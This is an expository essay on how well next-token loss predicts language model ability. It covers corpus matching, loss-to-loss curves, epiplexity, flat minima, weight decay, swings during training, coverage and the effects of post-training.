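If a corpus contains several kinds of text, its next-token loss is the average of the losses on each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the tokens. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 bits per token on chat and 1.0 on mathematics, while model B has 1.9 on chat and 1.2 on mathematics:

| Corpus | Model A | Model B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chat, 10% mathematics | 1.90 | 1.83 | B |
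| Two thirds chat, one third mathematics | 1.67 | 1.67 | Tie |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 1.50 | 1.55 | A |

The models are the same in every row. B has the lower loss when chat makes up more than two thirds of the corpus, and A does when it makes up less.

In the results of Huang and colleagues, which of two models has the lower loss depends on the text. On web pages, the largest Llama 2 model had a loss of 0.527 bits per character, against 0.559 for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. On mathematics papers, Mixtral had the lower loss, 0.394 against 0.429. On a mixture of the two, Mixtral would have the lower loss if mathematics papers made up more than about 48% of the characters. The gap on web pages is too large to be explained by which pages were sampled, because a model's loss typically varied by only about 0.002 bits per character from one random sample to another.

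Mixtral did better on the benchmarks, averaging 48.9% in mathematics against Llama 2's 40.4% and scoring almost the same on knowledge and common sense. Judged only by loss on web pages, Llama 2 would have looked like the better model.

Huang and colleagues gave web pages, code and mathematics papers equal weight when calculating their overall correlation of −0.93. An ordinary web crawl contains a far smaller share of mathematics. Equal weights seem reasonable for comparing models in three areas, but they reflect the researchers' judgement rather than the makeup of the text.

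### Matching the text to the test

Huang and colleagues also tried pairing benchmarks with the wrong text. They compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, and knowledge scores with the loss on code. They describe both correlations as significantly weaker than those for matching text. The table gives correlations calculated from the losses and scores they list for general-purpose models, without the three Qwen models in mathematics:

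| Benchmarks | Models | Matching text | Mismatched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 19 | −0.94 (web pages) | −0.83 (code) |
| Mathematics | 16 | −0.97 (mathematics papers) | −0.79 (web pages) |

Loss on mathematical text accounts for about 93% of the variation in mathematics scores, and loss on web pages accounts for about 63%. Loss on web pages still helps predict the scores, probably because more computing power both lowers loss and raises scores.

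Smaller mismatches also seem to matter. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation with loss strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when the researchers measured loss on a small collection of textbooks instead of web pages. Among the coding benchmarks, DS-1000, which tests data science, correlated most strongly with loss. The researchers suggest this is because their code sample came mostly from popular data science and machine learning projects.

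For some tasks, loss is a better proxy when it is measured on more than one kind of text. Huang and colleagues had models solve the word problems in GSM8K by writing a short program for each one, which takes both mathematics and coding. Loss on a mix of Python code and mathematics papers correlated better with these scores than loss on either alone.

The amount of text mattered less. The correlation for knowledge benchmarks stopped improving at about 3 million of the 131 million characters that Huang and colleagues had collected. A small corpus is therefore enough if it is the right kind of text, but researchers have to decide what kind that is. Huang and colleagues used simple rules of thumb and left finding the best corpus for a benchmark to future research. They also tried textbooks only after web pages had given a weaker result for MMLU. If researchers try enough corpora, one of them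 will correlate well with almost any benchmark by chance.

### Is the relation a straight line for code?

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier comparison on newer, specialised code models and found no clear correlation between loss and average score. They thought this was partly because the three benchmarks covered only Python and mostly tested code completion. Some models had also been trained on practice questions, while others gave the right answer in a form that the marking software couldn't read.

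They therefore assembled a wider set of tests in which models had to write, repair, explain and reason about code in several languages. They also gave every model a short round of extra training on 4,995 examples, intended to teach the answer format without adding new knowledge. One small model gave 136 empty answers on a Python benchmark before this training and one afterwards.

With these changes, the loss had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. If that logarithm rises linearly as loss falls, each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if a drop of 0.05 bits per character multiplies the score by 1.3, it raises a score of 20% to 26% and a score of 50% to 65%. Loss would then rank the models correctly but fail the test of equal steps, because the same drop would add more points to a better model's score. The curve also has to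 flatten eventually, because scores can't exceed 100%.

Xuyang and colleagues argue that the earlier study's straight line was one end of this curve, which looks straight over a short range. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second seems to be an error in the score itself. The results support a curve but don't establish its exact shape.

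Matching the text to the test also worked less well here than it did for Huang and colleagues. Loss on Python code fitted the Python scores well, but loss on code in SQL, a language for querying databases, fitted the SQL scores poorly. Xuyang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which contained far more Python than SQL.

### Predicting one loss from another

If the loss on one kind of text reliably predicted the loss on every other kind, the choice of corpus would matter little. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested this by training 528 models, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on six corpora. Some of the corpora contained only code and others contained none. For models trained on the same corpus, the loss on new text followed a curve of this form:

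loss on new text ≈ K × (loss on training corpus − E)^κ + E′

E is the estimated lowest possible loss on the training corpus. E′ is the loss on the new text that a model would have if it learned the training corpus perfectly. K and κ are numbers fitted to the data, and κ determines how the returns change as the model improves. The table shows this with K set to 1 and two exaggerated values of κ:

| Loss above E on training corpus | Loss above E′ if κ = 2 | Loss above E′ if κ = 0.5 |
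|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When κ is above 1, each further drop in loss on the training corpus brings a smaller drop on the new text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this pattern when they tested models trained on English web text on code.

The pattern was usually the opposite when the researchers measured loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Here κ was often below 1, so later drops in training loss brought larger gains. The researchers suggest that these questions resemble rare parts of the training corpus, which models learn only late in training or when they are large. This would fit Gao's argument that models learn common surface patterns first and rare inferences later.

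E′ was often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the new text. According to the fitted curves, a model trained on unlimited web text would still predict code worse than a model trained on code. The curves correctly predicted losses for models trained with 20 times as much computing power as those used to fit them. E and E′ are harder to check because they describe infinitely large models trained on infinite data.

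Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what moves these curves. They collected more than 6,000 copies of models, saved at different points in training, and compared groups that differed in one respect:

| What differed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | Large |
| Method of cutting text into tokens | Minor |
| Network design | Minor |
| Model size, context length, training settings | Almost none |

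The designs included transformers such as Llama as well as Mamba, which processes text very differently. The experiments by Du and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues had left open whether models with the same loss would differ in ability if the corpus or the design changed. These results suggest that ability at a given loss depends heavily on the corpus and only a little on the design.

Two models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained show how badly an average loss over several corpora can mislead. Both were Mamba models with 421 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which includes academic papers and code as well as web pages, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for their educational value.

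| Text | Loss of Pile model | Loss of FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.02 |
| Average of four other corpora | 3.57 | 3.53 |
| Average of all five corpora | 3.41 | 3.63 |
| Correct answers, average of five benchmarks | 4.70 | 3.88 |

The Pile model had the lower average loss over the five corpora, but the FineWeb-Edu model had the lower loss on the correct answers to every benchmark. Leaving the Pile out of the average would have reversed the ranking. Each model had an advantage on its own corpus, but the Pile model's was larger, presumably because so much of the Pile is unlike ordinary web pages. Both models were very small, and a lower loss on correct answers does not mean that either model answered many questions correctly.

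Huang and colleagues compared models whose training corpora probably differed less than these two, since large developers use similar mixtures of data. If developers' corpora become more specialised, a correlation found in earlier models may not hold for later ones.

### Could the loss fall while science stands still?

Matthew Barnett proposed a way of forecasting AI from the loss, using a scaling law that takes the amount of training data as an input but not its quality. A reader pointed this out and asked whether the overall loss could keep falling while scientific ability stayed the same. The reader reasoned that developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get, so any additional data for future models would have to come from other text.

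A model's overall loss can fall even if its loss on a small part of the corpus doesn't. Suppose scientific papers make up 1% of a corpus, and a model has a loss of 1.50 bits per token on them and 2.00 on everything else. Its overall loss is 1.995. If the loss on everything else falls to 1.90 and the loss on the papers stays the same, the overall loss falls to 1.896. If the loss on the papers had also fallen by 0.10, the overall loss would be 1.895. Someone who saw only the overall loss couldn't realistically tell the two cases apart, because they differ by only 0.001 bits per token.

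How likely this is depends on how much science a model can learn from other text. The results of Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest it would learn some, since lower loss on web text went with lower loss on the answers to school science questions. But school science is far more common on the web than the methods of a specialised laboratory. For those methods, the experiments on code may be the better comparison, because in them the benefit of more English text kept shrinking.

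Barnett himself warned that a scaling law fitted to internet text might be a poor guide to how hard scientific reasoning is to learn, and that forecasters needed better data on high-quality text. Measuring the loss separately on recent scientific papers would be a simple way to check whether it is still falling there.

### When a low loss is cheap

Some of the text in any corpus can raise or lower the loss without revealing much about ability. For example, a configuration file might include an access key of 32 random characters, each chosen from 16 symbols. No model can do better than 4 bits per character, or 128 bits for the whole key. Every model has a high loss on a corpus full of such keys, and the differences between models make up a smaller share of that loss.

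Repeated text lowers the average loss. Thousands of source files begin with the same licence notice, and a model that recognises the first few words can predict the rest almost perfectly. If such notices make up a fifth of a corpus and the model's loss on everything else is 1.0 bits, its average loss is about 0.8 bits, even though the notices don't make it any better at programming.

Memorised text is more harmful, because it can favour one model over another. Suppose a model has memorised 5% of a test corpus, so its loss on that part is zero instead of 2 bits per token. Its average loss is then 0.1 bits per token lower than it should be, which could easily be more than the real difference between two good models.

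To avoid this, Xuyang and colleagues used only code from repositories created between May and November 2024, after the cutoff dates of the models' training data. A new repository may contain old code copied from elsewhere, so they also removed near-copies.

They also excluded code written by language models, because it favours some models over others. In the earlier coin example, one model gives "heads" a probability of 3/4. Its average loss on human text is 1.21 bits, against 1 bit for a perfect model of human writers. But if that model writes the text, "heads" appears three times in four. Its loss is then 0.81 bits, while the perfect model of human writers still has a loss of 1 bit, so the worse model of human writing gets the lower loss.

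The same would apply, to a lesser extent, to models that resemble X or have trained on its output. Xuyang and colleagues even avoided using a language model to select good code for their corpus, because the code it chose might favour related models. Recent text is the best protection against memorisation, but the more recent a web page is, the more likely a language model wrote some of it.

### Separating structure from noise

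Random keys and repeated notices have very different losses, but a model learns almost nothing useful from either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as a measure of how much there is to learn from a dataset.

The measure starts from a way of describing data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns probabilities to the data, and the second is the data themselves, compressed using those probabilities. Only programs that run within a fixed time limit T are allowed. The best program, P*, is the one that makes the total length of the two parts as small as possible:

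P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity = |P*|

time-bounded entropy = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

X is the whole set of data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E means the expected value. Suppose three programs for the same data run within the time limit:

| What the program contains | Program | Compressed data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter frequencies | 1,000 bits | 600,000 bits | 601,000 bits |
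| Grammar and common facts | 50,000 bits | 400,000 bits | 450,000 bits |
| Grammar, facts and many memorised passages | 300,000 bits | 350,000 bits | 650,000 bits |

The second program has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 400,000 bits. The third program compresses the data further, but its extra length exceeds the bits it saves. The Hutter Prize also counts the length of the program, but it adds the two parts together, whereas epiplexity keeps them separate. Next-token loss corresponds only to the time-bounded entropy.

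Random strings have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every symbol the same probability. A string that repeats 01 also has almost none. Varied text and working code have much more, because a program must contain many separate pieces of knowledge to predict them well.

The time limit changes what counts as noise. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small secret number into a long, random-looking string of digits. With unlimited time, an observer could try every secret number and predict the string, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic limits, the string has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. By the same reasoning, the password on Yudkowsky's web page is noise to any model people could build.

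Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss at each training step is above the final loss. For example, if the loss on four successive batches of 1,000 tokens is 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token, and the final loss is 3, the estimate is 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 0 = 3,500 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so the estimate is small in both cases. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. This method isn't rigorous, and its estimates are usually several times larger than those from the more careful method, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

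One test of epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a network can learn from data, used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change at each step by a fixed rule. A network saw the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With one rule it learned the pattern almost immediately, and with another it never made any progress. With a third, its loss fell slowly throughout training, and only this rule produced high epiplexity. The programs that generate the three kinds of data are almost identical, so their length did not predict how much a network could learn.

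Finzi and colleagues ran a chess experiment that is more relevant to next-token loss. They trained models on records of the same games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which follows directly from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict moves that would lead to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity.

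The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the one trained on the harder format was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, even though it had the higher loss on its training data. This shows that a lower training loss can simply mean that a model had easier data. It doesn't show that the worse predictor of a given text is more capable, because each loss was measured on a different arrangement of the games.

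Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of data and found that web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. They think this helps explain why training on text gives models abilities that carry over to so many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't.

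Epiplexity measures how much a model can learn from data, but not whether what it learns is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task. If the town names in Gao's earlier example came up often enough in a corpus, they would count as structure, just as the rules of algebra would. Epiplexity therefore helps separate knowledge from noise, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge is reasoning or trivia. It could help developers choose training data, but it would not replace loss or benchmarks for comparing finished models.

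### What people don't write down

Even a carefully chosen corpus of human writing contains only what people wrote down. Its gaps include practical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and failed attempts. Scientists rarely publish experiments that didn't work, and mathematicians usually leave the weeks of wrong turns out of their finished proofs. Writers also omit physical details that every reader already knows, such as how hard to hit an egg when a recipe calls for cracking one.

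A predictor can sometimes work out what the author left out, as a reader of a detective story works out the culprit from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this problem. A program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of probabilities, and the network received the table with some entries missing. The program only needed to look up each entry. The network learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, a skill the program didn't have.

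This works only if the missing information leaves enough traces in the text and the search for it is short enough. In another experiment, the researchers hid part of the starting row of a cellular automaton. The computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, apparently because the network had to consider every combination of their values. A paper that omits months of failed work may be more like this experiment than the first one, which is like a paper that omits one obvious step.

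Other kinds of data can fill some of the gaps. Software developers' change records contain millions of examples of faulty code followed by the correction. Video shows how people hold tools and crack eggs. Finzi and colleagues estimate that video has even lower epiplexity than images of the same resolution, because successive frames are so similar. But even a small amount of structure could include the physical details that text lacks.

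Computers can also generate data that no person wrote. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and became better than any human. It could learn from its own failed attempts because the rules of chess determine who has won. There is no equally quick and reliable check on a historical argument or a business plan.

Training on model-generated data may make a model more capable without improving its loss on human text. For example, a model that has learned from self-play to choose better chess moves than people do won't necessarily predict people's moves any better. Developers could also measure the loss on the new data, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to other kinds of text.

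### Measuring the loss on answers

The most direct way to match the text to a task is to measure the loss on the task's reference answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave each model a question and measured its loss on only the correct answer, so licence notices, typos and chat had no effect on the result. The FineWeb-Edu model ranked above the Pile model on this measure.

Loss on a benchmark's answers measures the task more closely than loss on a large corpus, but it is noisier because benchmarks contain far less text. The more precise measure can sometimes give a better forecast, even though it is less relevant to the task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues forecast how a large model trained on a new corpus would do on several benchmarks, using an existing large model's loss on either its training corpus or the benchmark's answers. For HellaSwag, the loss on answers gave a slightly smaller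 error than the training loss, 1.2% against 1.6%. But it gave a larger error for a set of easy science questions (17.6% against 10.2%) and for the humanities questions in MMLU (23.1% against 2.8%).

The correlation between loss and benchmark scores also depends on the format of the questions. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues gave the models MMLU questions without the answer options and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. When they included the options in the question, as most people do, the correlation became much weaker. The largest Qwen model's score rose from 54.5% to 77.4%, while the smallest Llama 1 model's fell from 43.1% to 35.0%. Huang and colleagues suspected that some developers had trained their models for the usual format.

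Above all, somebody has to choose the tasks. This is easy for a developer who wants a model to answer chemistry questions, because those questions are the obvious test. For general intelligence, somebody must decide which abilities to include and how much each should count, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they gave ten abilities 10% each. Using generic loss doesn't avoid the problem of weighting, because it gives each subject a weight that depends on how much people have written about it and how much of that writing is in the corpus.

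## Can models with the same loss differ in ability?

Next-token loss is an average, so even on a well-chosen corpus, two models can have the same loss while making different mistakes. They can also give the same probabilities to every token but calculate them differently, which may matter when developers train the models further. Du and colleagues found little sign of either problem, since saved copies of their models with the same loss had about the same benchmark scores. But they trained all their models in much the same way, and researchers who changed the training method have found larger differences.

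### Same predictions, different calculations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for differences between models whose loss was about as low as possible. They generated text in three ways, using a random grammar, a process with hidden states, and an existing language model. Because they knew each generator's probabilities, they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models predicted a missing word instead of the next one, but the loss has the same form.

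To find out what a model had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations. The classifier had to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure. The table shows the results for two such tasks on text from the random grammar, which has an irreducible loss of 3.196:

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
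| Training with an added harmful goal | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The researchers designed the harmful goal to spoil a model's later performance without raising its loss. The hypothetical model in the last row, whose internal representations are just the correct probabilities, has a perfect loss but the worst results.

Models with similar loss also differed in ability when none had been sabotaged. Models kept improving on the later tasks after their loss had stopped falling. At nearly the same loss, larger models did 2.0% to 6.9% better than smaller ones, depending on the text.

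Liu and colleagues explain this by how flat the loss is around a model. A small change to the parameters raises the loss slowly for some models and sharply for others, even when their minimum loss is the same. Training keeps moving the parameters after the loss reaches its minimum, because each random batch of text pushes them in a slightly different direction. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that these pushes gradually move a model toward flatter regions. In one comparison, the model with the harmful goal scored 50.2% and the ordinary model 55.7%, and the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the weaker model.

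A toy language of opening and closing brackets suggests why flatter solutions might be more useful. Each sentence has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so a model can identify a hidden bracket by counting the rest. It can also combine many random features that give the right answer by chance. Those features largely cancel one another out, so a small change to the model's weights can make the answer wrong. Counting is the flatter solution, and it also helps with new tasks, such as measuring how unbalanced a string of brackets is.

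This is evidence about what a model can do after further training, and only indirectly about what it can do now. Two models that assigned the same probability to every possible text would behave identically until someone trained them further. The differences were also clearest near the irreducible loss, which is hard to reach on real text.

Flatness isn't a reliable substitute for loss either. Sagawa and Kojima (*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, 2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's chemical properties. The loss kept falling with more training, but task performance improved little, and flatness didn't predict task performance.

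### Compromise between kinds of text

A difference also appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on realistic mixtures of text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, note that a corpus combines many sources, such as code and mathematics, and that training on each source alone would lead to slightly different parameters. A model can reach the same average loss at a compromise between settings that are far apart, or in a region where the best settings for each source are close together. The second kind of model should do better on a new source.

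They prove this for a simple case in which the loss on every source has the same bowl shape and the sources are random samples from a larger collection. On average:

loss on a new source = training loss + a × σ² / K

K is the number of training sources, σ² measures how far apart their preferred settings are, and *a* is how steep the bowls are. With ten sources and *a* equal to 2, a σ² of 1 adds 0.2 to the loss on a new source, while a σ² of 0.1 adds 0.02. The training loss can be the same in both cases.

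Chen and colleagues then changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Their optimiser takes a series of small steps, each based on data from one source, then updates the model using the total movement. This favours changes that lower the loss on several sources at once. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they report improvements of 15% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH500 (another mathematics benchmark) and 4% on HumanEval, with nearly the same pretraining loss.

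The new optimiser lowered the loss by 0.012 on text unlike the training data. Someone who measured loss on that text would have chosen the better model, but would have had little reason to expect such a large gain in mathematics from such a small drop.

### Does the proxy survive being optimised?

Developers often choose training settings by comparing the resulting models' loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether this leads to the best finished model. They varied the strength of weight decay, the penalty on large parameters that Kim and colleagues also used, and kept the other settings fixed in their main experiments. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of a particular task. The twelve tasks included mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

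The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning with the one that, after it, gave the best average results on six reasoning tasks. The usual default is 0.1.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
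| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model with the lowest loss was the best after fine-tuning in only one of the five groups. In the last group, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 produced losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. The 0.3 and 1.0 models both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the 0.1 model, even though the 1.0 model's perplexity was about 10% higher than the 0.1 model's.

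One possible reason is that stronger weight decay organises a model's internal representations more simply. Han and colleagues found that a basic classifier could more easily identify the topic of a news article, or the sentiment of a film review, from the representations of models trained this way. These models also overfitted their training data less. Both findings are consistent with the models being easier to adapt, but neither proves that this caused the better results.

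Weight decay is a fair test of optimising for loss because nobody was trying to game the measure. Developers who chose the model with the lowest loss on text kept out of training would often choose wrongly. Loss was still useful for ruling out extreme settings, such as a weight decay of 10, and models with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning. It became unreliable among the last few good candidates, where the differences in loss were small and other effects could outweigh them.

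Kim and colleagues' models did improve on benchmarks when they optimised for loss. But they compared much larger changes in method, and mostly tested their models without further training for each task. Han and colleagues had at most ten models in each group, none above 4 billion parameters, and didn't use reinforcement learning. They also suggest that for very large models, or those trained for much longer, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the benefit of being easier to adapt.

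### Sudden changes during training

A model's behaviour can change a lot during training while its loss looks about the same. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of two families of open models, mainly the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. They used questions on which a shallow pattern leads to the wrong answer.

In one test, the prompt contains 32 arithmetic problems with correct answers that count up from 1, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. The model then has to answer 68 − 60. It outputs 33 if it continues the count and 8 if it does the subtraction.

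| Tokens of training, OLMo 3 32B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

Other tests gave similar results. The 32-billion-parameter model switched between the intuitive and the correct answers to trick questions. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the model has to give the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. In another test, the model received roughly 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, it identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him fluctuated between 20% and 95%.

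Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. The same copies had steady scores on ten ordinary datasets, so the tests weren't generally noisy. The swings remained when the researchers used the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of all-or-nothing scores, so they are unlikely to be the kind of scoring effect Schaeffer and colleagues described. A single further training step barely changed a model's answers, and averaging the parameters of five copies reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them.

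The researchers think shallow and general solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which one wins. In a small experiment, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on data chosen to encourage either counting or subtraction, and its behaviour became more stable in the intended direction. This supports their explanation for one test, but they didn't trace the competition inside the model.

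Switching between the two solutions barely affects a model's average loss on ordinary text, because few documents contain lists of sums whose answers happen to count upwards. Both rules fit all the examples in the prompt, just as two formulas fitted the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The test shows which rule a model follows when they conflict. A model that follows the counting rule may still be able to subtract perfectly well.

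But the preference seemed to matter after further training. Wen and colleagues compared a copy from 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well on their tests, with one from 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After the same additional training in mathematics, the earlier copy scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier copy also did better than the one from the end of pretraining. These were only a few copies from one training run, and which copies were best often depended on the test. Even so, developers who automatically use the last copy, or the one with the lowest loss, may be missing a better starting point.

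### Good on average, hopeless on some questions

A model's average loss also doesn't measure how its mistakes are distributed, which matters if the model can attempt each question many times. For example, it can write 16 programs for a programming problem and submit one that passes the tests.

Consider two models and ten questions, each with one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 on every question. Model B is certain of the correct answer on nine questions, but on the tenth it gives the correct answer a probability of about one in a million (2^(−20)):

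| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each correct answer | 2 bits on all ten | 0 bits on nine, 20 bits on one |
| Average loss per answer | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Correct with one attempt | 25% | 90% |
| Correct at least once in 16 attempts | 99% | 90% |

The models have the same loss, and the same loss per token if all the answers are equally long. Model B is much better with a single attempt, but it would hardly improve even with a thousand. Model A is better with 16 attempts, provided there is a way to recognise a correct answer.

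Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this difference with what they call the coverage profile. For N attempts, it is:

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a question, and y is a full answer drawn from the distribution of the training data. The answer's probability is p in that distribution and q under the model. The formula gives the share of answers whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of at least N, so lower is better. With N = 16 attempts, this share is 0 for model A, which underestimates the probability of correct answers by only a factor of 4, and 10% for model B.

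The researchers prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of repeated sampling to succeed. They also prove a link with loss:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N / e)

KL is the reducible loss over the whole answer, in nats. A low enough loss therefore guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee becomes useless for long answers. Suppose a model has a reducible loss of only 0.01 nats per token and an answer has 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10 nats. For 1,000 attempts, the formula then gives an upper bound of 170% on the share of badly covered answers, which any model satisfies.

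Training on next-token loss can do better than this formula suggests. The loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so training discourages a model from giving a correct answer almost no probability. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than the loss as training data grows, and need not get worse as answers get longer. They call this the coverage principle.

They also show that the loss can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose one answer in every thousand is of a kind that never appeared in training, and the model gives it zero probability. That one answer makes the average loss infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.9%.

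In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the reducible loss kept falling as training continued, while coverage sometimes got worse. Loss and coverage predicted success about equally well with a few attempts, but coverage predicted it better with many. The theory relies on assumptions that real language models may not meet, including that the training data contains correct answers to the task reasonably often. Coverage is also harder to use than loss, because calculating it exactly requires knowing the true probabilities of human text.

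### How post-training separates loss from ability

So far, developers have trained these models mainly to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, instead trains a model to write answers that score well. The model writes several answers to a question, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A model can achieve a high score while becoming worse at predicting human documents.

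In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback did better than their base versions on benchmarks and at writing long texts, but were worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. The researchers suggest that such a model relies on an implicit plan. When it answers the same prompt several times, certain phrases recur and help keep each answer coherent, which leaves less probability for documents without those phrases.

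For example, suppose people begin a certain kind of letter in four equally common ways, all of them good. A base model that gives each opening a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits on the choice. After reinforcement learning, the model might give one opening a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its average loss on people's letters is then about 5 bits, but it still opens its own letters well. The forum arithmetic described earlier is a similar case.

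Longer reasoning can improve a model's answers without changing its loss. When researchers measure loss on a web page, the model has to give each token a probability without reasoning first, but it can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a user's question. The extra reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, so its loss on the web page stays the same.

Repeated attempts can also help when there is no way to check the answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and its attempts are independent. If it answers 15 times, the majority answer is right about 79% of the time. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

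Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason for longer and to check its work. These skills may barely lower its loss on human text, which contains few failed attempts.

### Eighteen reasoning models

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested how well loss ranks models after post-training. They compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on 10 million tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and its accuracy on six difficult benchmarks.

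They also had three strong open models write solutions to the benchmark questions. Each of the 18 models then predicted these expert solutions token by token. The researchers calculated ten statistics from each model's predictions, such as how often the expert's token was among the five most likely, how uncertain the predictions were, and where the expert's token ranked. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens, which made 80 measures.

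A simple learning method then combined the 80 measures into one score. It learned how much weight to give each measure from the benchmark results of some of the models on four benchmarks, and the researchers tested it on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks, with 20 different samples of models. The table shows rank correlations with accuracy, where 1 means that the score put the models in exactly the right order:

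| Benchmark | Subject | Loss on web text | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad professional knowledge | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge in many fields | 0.54 | 0.88 |
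| Mean | | 0.36 | 0.81 |

If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.36 means putting about 62% of pairs of models in the right order, and 0.81 means about 81%. Guessing would get 50%.

Loss was still a weak predictor when it was measured on text that matched the test. An existing method called rBridge measures loss on expert solutions and gives more weight to tokens the expert was confident about. Its mean correlation was only 0.33. The best single measure that Patel and colleagues could select in advance reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78. The single measure they selected most often was how frequently a model's top prediction matched the expert's token, with more weight on rare tokens.

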